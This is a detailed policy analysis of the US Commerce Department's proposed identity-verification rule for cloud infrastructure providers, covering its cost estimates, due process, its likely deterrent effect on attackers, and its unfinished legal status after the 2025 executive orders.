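The diplomatic factor makes sense for countries, but could cause long delays in cases like the Cypriot firm's. The factor about foreign services partly overlaps with the existing ones, because the Secretary must already consider competitive harm to American providers and the effect on law enforcement investigations. It would still be useful, since the Secretary would have to consider directly whether customers and attackers would move abroad. SIIA made a similar point about identity checks, arguing that foreign providers may be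 less responsive to American inquiries. But an attacker who moves to a foreign server may lose the American IP address that made the attack look domestic.

### No chance to respond

The Cypriot firm would have no right under section 7.307 to see the evidence, reply before the determination or ask the Secretary to lift the measure later. By contrast, a provider facing a civil penalty would have 30 days to submit a petition, and OFAC lets people on its sanctions lists apply for removal.

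The firm might be able to sue. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2003 appeals court decision, *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft*, to show that courts can review how agencies use IEEPA. But that court upheld the government's action, and a foreign firm with few ties to the United States may have no constitutional right to a hearing. IEEPA also lets the government show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the other side.

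A better procedure would let targets respond without warning attackers in advance. The Secretary could impose an urgent measure immediately, give the target an unclassified summary of the evidence, and then allow 30 days for a reply. The unclassified determination already provides most of that summary, so the Department would only have needed to add the right to reply.

American providers also have a due process problem, because the Secretary may revoke a provider's exemption from the identity checks to impose a special measure. The Department probably included this power because one version of the exemption also waives section 7.307. Under that version, an exempt provider could keep serving the Cypriot firm until the Secretary revoked the exemption. The provider would then also have to start identifying all its foreign customers.

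BSA wanted providers to receive the reasons for a revocation and a chance to appeal. The Department could have avoided this conflict by stating that special measures apply to exempt providers too. The Secretary would then not need to revoke a careful provider's exemption because of what one of its customers did.

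## Estimating the cost of compliance

A federal agency that proposes a major rule normally publishes an estimate of the rule's costs and benefits, called a regulatory impact analysis. The Department of Commerce estimated that the identity checks, certifications and reports would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because the Department did not know how many companies the rule would cover, and estimated between 25 and 1,837.

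### Where the firm counts come from

The Department identified the 25 firms as a "core group" of providers operating in the United States but did not name them. It arrived at so few by assuming that these companies sell everything directly and that no American resellers exist. That is plainly untrue, and the same document contains provisions for American resellers.

For the high count, the Department added 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau had classified as telecommunications resellers in 2020. These companies buy capacity on other companies' networks and sell telephone and data services to the public. The Department acknowledged that most of these firms probably don't resell cloud infrastructure, but included them all because they could be doing so.

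The result is not an upper limit, because it includes many irrelevant companies and leaves out most web hosts. In the Department's high estimate, the average firm pays about $93,000 a year. At that rate, the 17,000 hosting and data processing firms cited by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition would pay about $1.6 billion a year. That total is probably too high, since many of these firms process data for clients and don't rent out servers.

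### The seven cost lines

The Department of Commerce divided compliance into seven tasks and estimated how long each would take. It priced an operations manager's time at $118 an hour and a lawyer's at $157, double their average wages, to cover benefits and overhead. It spread the one-time costs over ten years. The totals below use a discount rate of 7 percent.

| Task | Staff time per firm | Low estimate | High estimate |
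|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | 12 hours, once | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Developing an identification program | 80 hours, once | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Implementing the program | 33 to 330 hours a year | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the program | 36 to 312 hours a year | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certification | 13 to 29 hours a year | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | 130 hours, once | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
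| Processing reports from resellers and on AI training | 28 to 80 hours a year | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| Total | | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

The low total differs slightly from the published $270,672 because the Department took the bottom of its range from a second calculation at 3 percent and the top from this one. Spreading out the one-time costs affects the estimate more. Companies would have to pay those costs at the start, and counting them in full then brings the high estimate for the first year to about $208 million.

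The Department assumed that not every provider would do every task. In the low case, five of the 25 providers already have an adequate program and only about six have foreign resellers to educate. In the high case, all 1,837 providers need a program and 1,378 have foreign resellers.

Implementing and updating the programs account for 84 percent of the high estimate. The Department expected firms to spend slightly more on updating their written programs than on checking customers. In the high case, each firm updates its program three times a year, and each update takes a manager two weeks and a lawyer three days. The rule would routinely require only one update a year, and at that rate the high estimate would fall by $48.5 million.

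### Twenty minutes per customer

The cost of implementing a program depends on how long it takes to check a customer. The Department of Commerce assumed an operations manager would need about 20 minutes to collect and verify the details for each new foreign account. At $118 an hour, that costs $39 per account.

Twenty minutes may be enough to identify one person with a passport, but is unlikely to be enough for a company owned through a holding company in another country.

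The number of accounts is a bigger problem. The Department assumed that each firm would open 100 accounts subject to the rule per year in the low case and 1,000 in the high case, and gave no source for either number. With 20 firms running programs, the low case implies only 2,000 new foreign accounts a year across the American industry. The high case implies about 1.8 million, but it assigns the same number to every firm, whether Amazon or a small telephone reseller.

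A large provider that opened a million new foreign accounts a year would pay about $39 million to check them, at $39 each. That is nearly a quarter of the Department's high estimate for the whole industry. The checks would take about 330,000 hours, or the full-time work of 165 people.

A provider of that size would almost certainly automate most of the work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition described providers hiring identity verification companies and connecting their sign-up pages to those companies' systems, which can compare an identity document with a live image of the customer. But ITIF argued that identity checks remain manual where people don't have electronic identification, and that providers would have to examine documents in many languages remotely. BSA also expected manual checks and thought they would be difficult and expensive to scale.

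If such a company charged $2 per check and staff still spent 20 minutes on one in every 20 accounts, the large provider's annual bill would fall from $39 million to about $4 million. The $2 fee is only an illustration, but the saving would be large at any similar price. The saving would be smaller for company accounts, because software that reads a passport cannot identify who controls a holding company.

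Automation also requires upfront engineering work. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering and more than $1 million to set up an identification program. At the prices above, automation saves about $35 per account, so it would take nearly 29,000 accounts to recover $1 million. The large provider would reach that number in 11 days, but a firm with 1,000 new foreign accounts a year would need 29 years. The smaller firm would do better to keep checking customers by hand or find a cheaper ready-made service.

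### What the estimate leaves out

The Department of Commerce did not estimate the proposed rule's benefits in dollars because it lacked the data. It wrote that the costs of attacks are "undoubtedly high" and that any disruption would harm industries that depend on the cloud. Much of this discussion concerns attackers who exploit weaknesses in cloud services or knock them offline, but the rule mainly targets attackers who rent servers and use them against someone else. Even a good estimate of the harm described would therefore not have measured the rule's benefits.

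ITIF argued that without better evidence about the threat, nobody could tell whether the system was worth its cost. The criticism is fair, although secrecy and undetected attacks make such evidence hard to collect. The Department could instead have calculated how many break-ins the rule would have to prevent to break even, and let readers judge whether that was plausible. For example, if the rule cost $171.7 million a year and a typical serious break-in cost its victims $5 million, the checks would have to prevent about 34 break-ins a year.

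The cost estimate is also incomplete. The Department could not count foreign resellers because providers keep that information private. It left out the resellers' compliance costs because they would fall on foreign companies, though providers might still bear some of them if resellers demanded lower prices to compensate.

Even the estimated cost of supervising resellers does not depend on how many a provider has. The Department assumed a provider would need 130 hours to educate all of them. A provider with 200 foreign resellers would therefore have 39 minutes per reseller to explain the rule and help develop and run an identification program.

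The Department estimated that each AI report would take 20 minutes. It combined this work with the processing of resellers' reports and applied the combined cost only to firms likely to have foreign resellers. Under this method, a provider with no foreign resellers would apparently spend nothing on AI reports, even if foreign customers trained large models on its machines.

The estimate leaves out the cost of engineering to detect training runs. That cost would be small if the rule set a high computing threshold, because a provider could find most candidates in its billing records. It would be much larger if the rule depended on a model's capabilities.

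All seven lines of the cost estimate cover only managers' and lawyers' time, with nothing for software, identity verification services or the secure storage of two years of records. The Department also left out the cost of confirming that American customers are American. It assumed that no firm would choose an exemption, so it did not estimate the cost of an abuse deterrence program.

The Department left a similar gap in its separate estimate of paperwork hours. It counted customer checks as part of starting a program but omitted them from the hours for later years, although new customers would keep arriving.

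The Department's estimate of the government's own costs contains an arithmetic error. It expected two employees to spend ten hours each per filing on 500 filings, at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000, not the $409,200 it published. If all 1,837 firms in the high case filed once a year, the same review would cost about $3.8 million.

### The commenters' figures

Few commenters offered numbers. NetChoice called the identity checks "hugely burdensome", and Kelly and Saade expected significant compliance costs, but none of them gave an estimate. The two main rival estimates came from banking.

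SIIA estimated that identification programs would cost the industry $2.5 billion a year, about 15 times the Department's high estimate. American banks spent $25 billion, or 5.2 percent of their revenue, on "know your customer" compliance in 2019, and SIIA applied the same percentage to the American IaaS industry's revenue of $48.6 billion.

This comparison is weak. As Kelly and Saade explain, "know your customer" is a broader duty than customer identification, because it also includes managing the risk from a customer throughout the life of an account. The proposed rule would involve some rechecking of identities, but cloud providers would not have to examine payments for signs of money laundering. Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of checks, since a provider might earn $10 million from one large customer or from 100,000 small ones.

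The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software. In the survey, a customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Nearly all the banks had at least 500 employees managing this work, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. The coalition contrasted this staffing with the Department's high estimate, in which a provider spends less than an hour a day on its checks.

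At those prices, a million new accounts would cost between $500 million and $4.5 billion. But banks open ordinary personal accounts in far less than 31 days, so the survey probably describes reviews of large corporate clients. It suggests that checking customers with complicated ownership may be expensive, but it is little help in estimating the cost of checking someone who rents a $5 server with a bank card.

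The coalition also argued that the Department's estimates of the number of accounts were too low by orders of magnitude, citing nearly 200 million live websites and more than a billion VPN users worldwide. These totals include people who already have accounts, American customers, and customers of foreign companies, so they don't measure how many new foreign accounts American providers open each year. VPNs and many web hosting services may also fall outside the definition of IaaS. The coalition was still right that 1,000 accounts is far too few for a large provider, and its members could have supplied better numbers from their own records.

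The most useful figure is the coalition's $1 million for a smaller company to set up a program, because it comes from the industry the rule would cover. The Department estimated $9,440 for developing a program, less than a hundredth as much. The coalition did not name the member company or show how it reached the figure, and the Department's estimate covers only the planning. The realistic cost is probably between the two, and much closer to the Department's for a small host that checks a few passports by hand.

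CCIA raised a different concern, warning that providers would stop offering many free security services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. If the rule covered such a service, each new foreign user would cost the provider $39 in staff time and bring in no money. Even a $2 automated check might be too expensive for a service with millions of free users. CCIA gave no figures, but its concern is a good reason to exempt free services that are of little use to attackers.

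CCIA, the coalition and Voci argued that compliance would take money away from detecting abuse. The concern is more serious for small firms. A host with ten employees may have one person who handles both abuse complaints and compliance, and the Department's high estimate of 312 hours a year for updates would take up nearly two months of that person's time.

### Small firms

Federal law requires agencies to consider how a proposed rule would affect small businesses. The Department of Commerce believed four large providers dominate the IaaS market, but could not tell how many small ones there were. It noted that 99 percent of telecommunications resellers had 500 or fewer employees, so nearly all the firms in its high estimate would be small. It did not compare the costs with what a small firm earns.

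The rule would cost small firms more per customer, because some of the work varies little with the number of customers. A host with 100 new foreign accounts a year would spend about $3,900 checking them. Updating and certifying its program would cost another $6,600 to $43,200 on the Department's figures, or $66 to $432 per account. For the provider with a million accounts, the same work would add less than five cents per account.

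Voci expected the identity checks to be prohibitively expensive for small providers and new entrants, which would have to set up compliance teams. On the Department's low figures, a small host without foreign resellers would pay about $10,500 a year, which most established businesses could afford. At the high average of $93,000, Voci's prediction would be right for many small firms, since a host with annual revenue of $500,000 would spend almost a fifth of it on compliance.

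Shared programs could reduce these costs. Companies that only resell could adopt their suppliers' programs, and Kelly and Saade suggested that large providers could run the programs for them as a service. If all 1,812 resellers in the high case avoided the cost of updating their own programs, the Department's high estimate would fall by about $72 million, or 42 percent. The Department mentioned the option of adopting a supplier's program but assumed nobody would use it. Small hosts that own their servers could not use it.

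The Department considered exempting small firms but decided against it. It reasoned that attackers could use even a small provider's services to attack the wider network, putting critical infrastructure and the economy at risk. This is a strong argument against a complete exemption. A small host's server can give an attacker an American IP address just as well as a large provider's can, and attackers would soon learn which hosts did not have to check identities.

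The Department compared its proposal only with exempting all small firms and with issuing no rule. It did not consider keeping the identity checks for small hosts while reducing the related paperwork. For example, it could have let small hosts use a standard program written by the Department, certify it every three years and take an extra year to comply. Attackers would have gained little from these concessions, because small hosts would still have had to check their foreign customers.

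## Judging whether the checks would deter attackers

The costs of the identity checks would be easier to justify if the checks clearly reduced attacks. Most of the industry groups that commented in 2024 doubted they would, but there was little data on the question, and many of the critics relied on the same report.

### Who commented

The proposal drew 522 submissions to docket DOC-2021-0007, according to the law firm Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The advance notice had drawn 21. Akin did not separate organizations from individuals, so it is hard to tell from the total who objected.

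Trade associations wrote many of the most detailed letters. The Consumer Technology Association (2024) and the Blockchain Association (2024) also filed comments, as did Microsoft. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that the company wanted the Department of Commerce to require providers to collect only the most useful data.

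Civil liberties groups worried mainly about privacy. CDT supported the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American infrastructure but objected to much of the method. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised concerns about collecting and disclosing users' information. AI policy groups were more supportive. The Center for AI Policy endorsed the proposal's aims, and the CSET researchers supported the identity checks.

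In the joint letter published by CCIA, eleven associations told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the checks would do little for national security. They also asked her to split the rule in two so that the Department could spend longer on the AI reports. At least four of the signatories also filed separate comments, so the letter added at most seven new voices. The signatures from outside the cloud industry are more informative. The Cyber Threat Alliance and the Cybersecurity Coalition represent security companies. Two other signatories represent Japanese electronics firms and German industry, which is some evidence that the proposal worried businesses in allied countries.

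The joint letter, ITIF, Voci and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition all cited a 2023 report by the advisory committee NSTAC, which found that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse. According to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*, Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote that report with Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan. Amazon replied that Schmidt had acted as a committee member and that the members approved the recommendations unanimously. The finding may still be right, but the four letters are not independent evidence for it because they all cite the same report.

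The report is based on briefings in which opinions were mixed. Some officials told NSTAC that identity checks would make it easier to monitor threats, partly by standardizing the data that providers collect. Another official had no data on whether the checks would be useful. The committee's finding also concerned the 2021 order, including a requirement for national identification numbers that the Department later dropped. The finding therefore does not fully apply to the 2024 proposal, although dropping that requirement would hardly make the checks harder to evade.

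Some of the strongest support came from current and former officials speaking to reporters. A senior Biden administration official told The Record in 2023 that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are, especially when customers could abuse the service. Mark Montgomery, who had run a congressional commission on cybersecurity, said the NSTAC report made him wonder whether anyone in the industry wanted higher standards. Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, told The Record that so much now depends on the cloud that the government has to act. He cited the 2023 theft of officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud, but those hackers exploited weaknesses in the cloud itself, so checking the identities of people who rent servers would not have stopped them.

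### Stopping the account from opening

In its advance notice, the Department of Commerce (2021) aimed to deter attackers from using American infrastructure and to help investigate those who did. The checks can deter attackers either by leading providers to refuse them accounts or by making servers so slow or expensive to get that some attackers give up.

A provider can verify a customer's identity without learning what the customer plans to do. A hacker with a genuine passport and no public record of crime would pass the check. In its cost estimate, the Department of Commerce assumed that providers would also compare customers with government lists of known attackers, but this would mostly catch people careless enough to sign up under a listed name.

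The check would do more against customers who invent a name and address. An invented identity may satisfy a provider that asks only for an email address and a payment method, but it would often fail if the provider examined documents. Nobody knows how many attackers invent their identities. NSTAC heard of no rigorous study comparing ways to tell foreign abusers from domestic ones.

The committee described three ways an attacker can get a server: signing up as an ordinary customer, using a stolen card or identity, and taking over someone else's account. The Institute for Security and Technology added a fourth, in which an American signs up on the attacker's behalf. The table gives the likely result of each under the proposed rule, based on the rule's design because there are no measured rates.

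| How the attacker gets a server | Would the check prevent it? | Where the records would lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rents in their own name | Only if the name is on a list | To the attacker |
| Invents an identity | Often, if the provider examines documents | To a false name, with payment and connection records |
| Uses a stolen identity | Sometimes | First to the victim of the theft |
| Has an American sign up | Rarely | To the American, who may know the attacker |
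| Takes over an existing account | No, because no new account opens | First to the account's owner |
| Rents from a foreign company on its own servers | No | To a company outside the rule |

ITIF argued that the attackers the government most wants to find are the most likely to get around the checks. Its example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used valid accounts and kept its access to some victims' systems for at least five years. This is good evidence that identity checks would not stop every serious attacker, but weaker evidence about attackers who rent servers, since a group that uses stolen access to enter a victim's network may not need to rent any.

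The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also argued that rented servers pose no special risk, because a criminal could buy a used laptop and connect to open Wi-Fi. It even thought the servers were safer, because the provider can watch for abuse. This argument overlooks that a hacker in Moscow can rent a server in Ohio within minutes, but can't easily travel there to use a café's Wi-Fi.

A more serious objection is that checks on foreigners encourage attackers to pose as Americans. NSTAC expected attackers to make more use of American IP addresses, telephone numbers and street addresses. The proposed rule would require providers to do some checking of customers who claim to be American, so posing as one would not always work. Asking more of American customers would make it harder, but would also strengthen the privacy objections.

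### Tracing the user afterwards

Identity records could help investigators even if the checks never stopped an attacker from opening an account. Investigators who trace an attack to an American server can use legal process to get the customer's details from the provider. Under the proposed rule, those details would include a verified name, a payment source and a log of connections.

Investigators can often get some information about an attacker already. NSTAC worked through a case in which an attacker emails malicious software to an American victim and controls it from a rented server. Each company involved sees only part of the attack. The hosting company may see the attacker's billing details, the address used to log in and any other control servers the attacker has rented from it. The company that registered the attacker's domain name has contact and payment details. The internet service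 provider may see only which machines exchanged data, when and how much.

The proposed rule would therefore add less at a careful provider than at one that keeps few records. The gain could be largest at foreign resellers, some of which may record nothing about their customers. People who briefed NSTAC complained that the checks then under discussion did not clearly address resellers. President Biden added the reseller duty about a month after the committee approved its recommendations, so the complaint was out of date by the time the Department published the proposal.

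Customer records that contain false details can still help investigators. Suppose an attacker opens five accounts with one provider under five stolen names and pays for all five from one virtual currency wallet. Once investigators connect one account to an attack, the provider can search for the wallet and find the other four. Connection records from the servers rented through those accounts might then point to victims who don't yet know about the break-in. The Department of Commerce mentioned this benefit in the preamble, where it complained that attackers' use of rented servers makes their victims harder to identify.

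The connection log may lead only to a VPN or a hijacked computer, and investigators then have to ask another company, perhaps abroad, for information. ITIF also doubted that a fixed list of details would be useful, because the information investigators need varies from case to case. The full set of information they need does vary, but a payment source and a connection log are useful starting points in many cases.

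CDT said the purpose of keeping the records was prosecution. An ordinary criminal may eventually travel to a country that will arrest them. An American court will probably never try a Russian intelligence officer, but identifying one could still support sanctions or a special measure.

The case for tracing attackers is stronger than the case for refusing them accounts, because tracing doesn't require the check to catch every false identity at sign-up. It best supports keeping payment and connection records, since investigators have to rely on those when the name is false, and a provider can keep them without asking every customer for a passport.

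### Raising the attacker's cost

Bryson Bort, the founder of a security company, told The Record that identity checks add a step without solving the whole problem. The extra step matters most to attackers who discard accounts quickly, since they would have to repeat it for each new account.

The checks would deter scammers who need to profit from each account more than they would deter intelligence agencies. As an example with invented prices, if a stolen identity good enough to pass the check cost $50, an agency using 100 accounts a year would spend $5,000, which it would barely notice. A scammer who earned $30 from each account would lose $20 every time and have to find another method. The Institute for Security and Technology expected the checks to be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state hackers.

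The checks would probably have more effect on small-time fraud than on state-backed attacks, which is awkward for a rule based on national security. O'Brien had defended the 2021 order by citing break-ins such as SolarWinds, which American officials blamed on Russian intelligence. The checks might still hamper some state-backed groups that rent many cheap servers, if finding a new identity for each server took more time than those groups could spare.

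NSTAC itself gave some support to this argument. Its description of the industry's best practices included companies that slow down sign-ups, ask for a name, address and telephone number, and may refuse customers whose details don't match. It concluded that such practices play a significant role in raising attackers' costs. The committee therefore accepted that identity information can be useful, but objected to making a fixed set of checks compulsory for foreigners.

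Fraudulent customers often don't pay, and abuse damages a provider's reputation, so providers have their own reasons to make these checks. The best economic argument for a legal duty is that the victim of an attack bears most of the harm. A provider may therefore stop checking once further checks would cost it more than they save, even if they would be worthwhile for everyone else.

The duty to identify customers could also harm innocent people. People who briefed NSTAC expected criminals to steal more identities to meet demand from attackers, and a break-in at a provider would expose its honest customers' documents. Any assessment of the checks would have to weigh this harm against the extra burden on attackers.

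Michael Daniel, president of the Cyber Threat Alliance and a former Obama administration official, told The Record that national security might justify a large expense, but asked whether other methods would do the same job for less. His alliance later signed the joint letter favoring behavior monitoring and worked with the Institute for Security and Technology on its study of that approach.

### Losing customers and attackers to foreign companies

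ITIF thought attackers would lie to pass the checks, while honest foreign customers would choose providers outside the United States because of delays and worries about American surveillance. It compared the proposal to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that requires American companies to hand over data in response to legal process even when they store it abroad. European governments have used that law to justify restrictions on American cloud companies, and ITIF expected France, among others, to use the identity checks in the same way.

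ITIF also argued that cloud companies need to move data across borders to detect attacks. In 2022 Google stopped what was then the largest recorded attack of its kind, which reached 46 million requests per second, partly because it noticed unusual traffic from Brazil, India, Indonesia and Russia at the same time. If new privacy disputes led governments to restrict these data transfers, American companies would see less of such traffic. This danger is plausible, but the identity checks would cause it only if several things went wrong.

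The fear of losing customers is reasonable, but none of the main critics estimated how many would leave. NetChoice wrote only that many might. Some customers in Europe already avoid American providers because of the CLOUD Act, and others stay despite it. A useful estimate would count only those who would stay under the current law but leave because of an identity check, and that number probably depends on how long the check takes.

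If attackers moved to providers abroad, American police could no longer serve legal process on those providers. But NSTAC noted that the move could create opportunities for agencies that collect intelligence overseas. The NSA is not allowed to monitor American networks, so attackers who leave them lose some legal protection. They also lose their domestic IP addresses, which may help companies that block suspicious foreign traffic.

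### Evidence since the proposal

In 2025 Kelly and Saade reported that attackers were still using throwaway cloud accounts, and also disguising their traffic with hijacked computers, routers and household devices. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen cloud account credentials, often for dormant accounts. A check at sign-up would not stop a thief from using a dormant account whose owner had passed the check years earlier, and it might make that account more valuable to thieves.

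The reseller problem also persisted, according to CISA's 2025 guidance on bulletproof hosts. This is a reason to check resellers, although a host that knowingly serves criminals could falsify its records.

Attackers misuse AI models as well as servers. CDT cited a February 2024 finding by Microsoft and OpenAI that attackers were already using AI as a productivity tool. But the proposed rule would probably not cover most sales of model access, because the customer sends requests to the seller's model and can't run their own software. The rule would cover an attacker who ran an open model on a rented American server, but that attacker could avoid the checks by running the model on their own machine.

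None of this evidence can show how well the rule would have worked, because it describes attackers who never faced it. If half of all malicious accounts today were new ones opened under false names, the checks might eliminate those accounts, or the same attackers might switch to stolen ones, leaving the total unchanged. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, since investigators learn most about the attackers they catch.

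If the Department went ahead, ITIF wanted it to set criteria for success, collect baseline data and review the results. This was one of the more useful suggestions in the docket. A count of attacks would be misleading, because attacks would probably increase with or without the rule. Providers could instead record whether each abusive account they closed was newly opened, stolen or resold, starting a year before the checks began. If abuse through new accounts fell and abuse through stolen accounts rose by the same amount, the checks would only have changed the attackers' methods.

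## Establishing the rule's legal status since January 2025

The Department of Commerce has not published a final rule, and none of these checks can begin until it does. The latest dated evidence is from 8 September 2026, when no final version was under White House review. There is no sign that the Department has withdrawn the proposal, although by September 2025 the proposal no longer appeared in published lists of the Department's active rules.

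The proposal also lost part of its legal basis when President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had called for AI training reports and identity checks by foreign resellers. The 2021 order, which called for identity checks by providers themselves and for special measures, appears to be still in force.

### How to look up an unfinished rule

Every federal rulemaking keeps one Regulation Identifier Number (RIN) from the first draft to the final rule. The cloud proposal's RIN is 0694-AJ35. Searching by RIN is safer than searching by title, because the Department has also listed a separate rule called "Cloud Computing Products and Services", which concerns cloud services from companies under a foreign adversary's control.

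| Where to look | What to look for | What a blank result means |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned rules, normally published twice a year | Whether the agency plans to act within 12 months, plans to act later, or has finished or withdrawn the rule | The agency may have shelved the rule |
| Review lists of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant rules before publication | A draft final rule | Publication is probably not close |
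| Federal Register | A final rule or a notice of withdrawal | The proposal is probably still open |
| Code of Federal Regulations | Duties that companies must obey now | The proposal binds nobody |

Agencies usually announce a withdrawal in the Federal Register, but they sometimes record it only in the Unified Agenda. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025), each edition lists rules withdrawn since the previous one.

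A rule can also be missing from the active lists without the agency having withdrawn or abandoned it. OIRA (2017), for example, once published a separate list of inactive RINs.

### The rule in the agendas, 2024 to 2026

The Department of Commerce's *Spring 2024 Semiannual Agenda of Regulations* (2024), printed that August, listed the cloud rule at the final rule stage, with a target completion date of December 2024. The Department was still assessing the public comments and wrote that it would issue a final rule afterward.

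No final rule had been issued by December 2024. The fall 2024 agenda still listed it at the final rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024).

In February 2025, after the change of administration, the Department asked the Federal Register (2025) to withdraw its semiannual agenda shortly before publication. Judging by the date, this was the printed version of the fall 2024 edition. The Department was withdrawing only the agenda, not the rules listed in it, though anyone searching for a withdrawal of the rule could easily misread the notice.

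The new administration released its first regulatory agenda on 4 September 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists 51 proposed and final rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the cloud rule is not among them. The list does not include long-term, completed or withdrawn rules, so the Department could have moved the cloud rule to any of those categories. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg named two withdrawn rules in its summary of the same agenda, one on exports controlled for crime control reasons and the other on the country groups used in export licensing.

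The next edition did not appear until 3 July 2026. The administration seems to have decided on a single agenda for the year, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). This time Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, covered short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn rules, and the cloud rule is not in any of these groups.

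That summary is the best evidence about the 2026 agenda, but the firm selected rules that affect international trade and could have left out one about cloud customers. However, it included several technology supply chain rules from the office responsible for the cloud proposal, so it might well have included this one if it had been on the agenda. The omission makes it less likely that the Department was actively working on the rule, but does not show whether the Department withdrew it.

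The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 supports the same conclusion. It lists the Bureau's three most important planned actions, which concern AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones.

OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), the White House review list, dated 8 September, includes two rules from the Bureau, one on critical technologies and one on space-related exports, but not the cloud rule. The Department could have submitted the cloud rule since then, but it had left the rule off its list of priorities and would have had to complete the review and publish the rule within three months.

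The rule is therefore best described as "proposed and unfinished". It also looks inactive, but that is an inference from its absence. Only an entry under its RIN or a Federal Register notice could establish that the Department had withdrawn it.

### The two orders of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order along with many of President Biden's other orders. The revocation mainly affected the Secretary of Commerce's authority to finalize the proposed rule. It did not cancel the proposed rule itself, which is the Department's own document.

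The Secretary can use only the IEEPA powers that a President has delegated, and each of the two orders behind the rule contained its own delegation. When Trump revoked the 2023 order, the Secretary lost the delegated power to require AI training reports and identity checks by foreign resellers. The 2021 delegation did not depend on the 2023 order.

The interim computing threshold lapsed with the 2023 order, so the Department would now have no default test for deciding which models providers must report. Other definitions would still be usable if the Department regained the authority to require reports, because it copied them into the rule text. For example, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an archived copy of that text, includes the full definition of a dual-use foundation model.

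On 23 January, Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI. He told his advisers to work with agencies to review everything done under the revoked order and identify any actions that conflicted with his new AI policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as appropriate and as the law allowed.

The AI and reseller provisions fall within that review because the Department wrote them to carry out the 2023 order. The order of 23 January did not rescind them automatically. It required reviewers to judge each action but not to publish their findings, so the lack of a published decision about the cloud rule is consistent with several outcomes, including a decision to leave it alone.

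Also on 20 January, Trump told agencies not to propose or issue rules until an official he had appointed or designated had reviewed them. This would have delayed a final cloud rule that was nearly ready, but the Department could still publish one after a review.

### Whether the 2021 order still stands

Trump signed the 2021 order during his first term, and his revocations of 20 January 2025 targeted Biden's orders. The two main cybersecurity orders of 2025 also left the 2021 order in place.

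| Order | Change to the 2015 cyber sanctions | Effect on the 2021 order's cloud provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Biden, 16 January 2025 | Broadened the grounds for sanctions, for example to cover more ransomware activity | None |
| Trump, 6 June 2025 | Limited sanctions for cyberattacks to foreign persons | None |

In June, Trump also removed parts of Biden's January order, including its support for digital identity documents in public benefit programs. The Department had asked commenters whether cloud providers should be able to accept digital identification, but neither order settled that question.

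The 2021 order also depends on the national emergency that President Obama declared on 1 April 2015. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the preceding 90 days, the President publishes a renewal in the Federal Register and notifies Congress. If this emergency ended, the Secretary could no longer use IEEPA powers that depended on it, even if the 2021 order remained in place.

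Presidents renewed the emergency each year through 2025. Trump relied on it when he amended the sanctions in June 2025, and that November the Treasury used them against Media Land, a Russian hosting company accused of serving ransomware groups.

The emergency needed another renewal by 1 April 2026. Trump very probably renewed it, because his administration was using sanctions that depended on it. This is an inference, so before relying on the 2021 order, a lawyer would need to find the 2026 renewal notice and check the Federal Register's tables of executive orders for any later revocation.

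### Which parts still have an order behind them

If the emergency continues, the proposed rule divides as follows.

| Section | Original instruction | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| 7.302, identity checks by American providers | 2021 order | Instruction remains |
| 7.303, identity checks by foreign resellers | 2023 order | Express instruction gone |
| 7.304 and 7.305, certification and inspections | No separate instruction; they support the other duties | Usable for American providers' identity checks, but not for AI reports |
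| 7.306, exemptions | 2021 order | Instruction remains |
| 7.307, special measures | 2021 order | Instruction remains |
| 7.308, AI training reports | 2023 order | Instruction gone |
| 7.309 and 7.310, penalties and reporting violations | IEEPA and the duties being enforced | Usable for the duties that remain |

The Department would have to edit some sections that still have legal support. The purpose clause in section 7.300 cites the 2023 order, and both the certification form and the criteria for compliance assessments refer to AI training.

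The reseller duty is the hardest to classify. The 2021 order required the Secretary to set standards for verifying foreign "sub-lessees", a term that could include people who rent American servers from a foreign reseller. The Department could argue that making resellers verify those people is a practical way to meet this requirement. But those standards were for American providers, and Biden added an express duty for resellers two years later. A provider challenging section 7.303 could argue that this addition would have been unnecessary if the 2021 order already covered resellers.

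If the reseller duty were dropped, the American provider in the earlier examples would still have to identify the Dutch hosting company as a foreign customer, but would not have to make that company identify its own customers. Because the 2021 order expressly covers resale, the Secretary could still use a special measure against a reseller with a pattern of serving attackers, but only after attacks had occurred.

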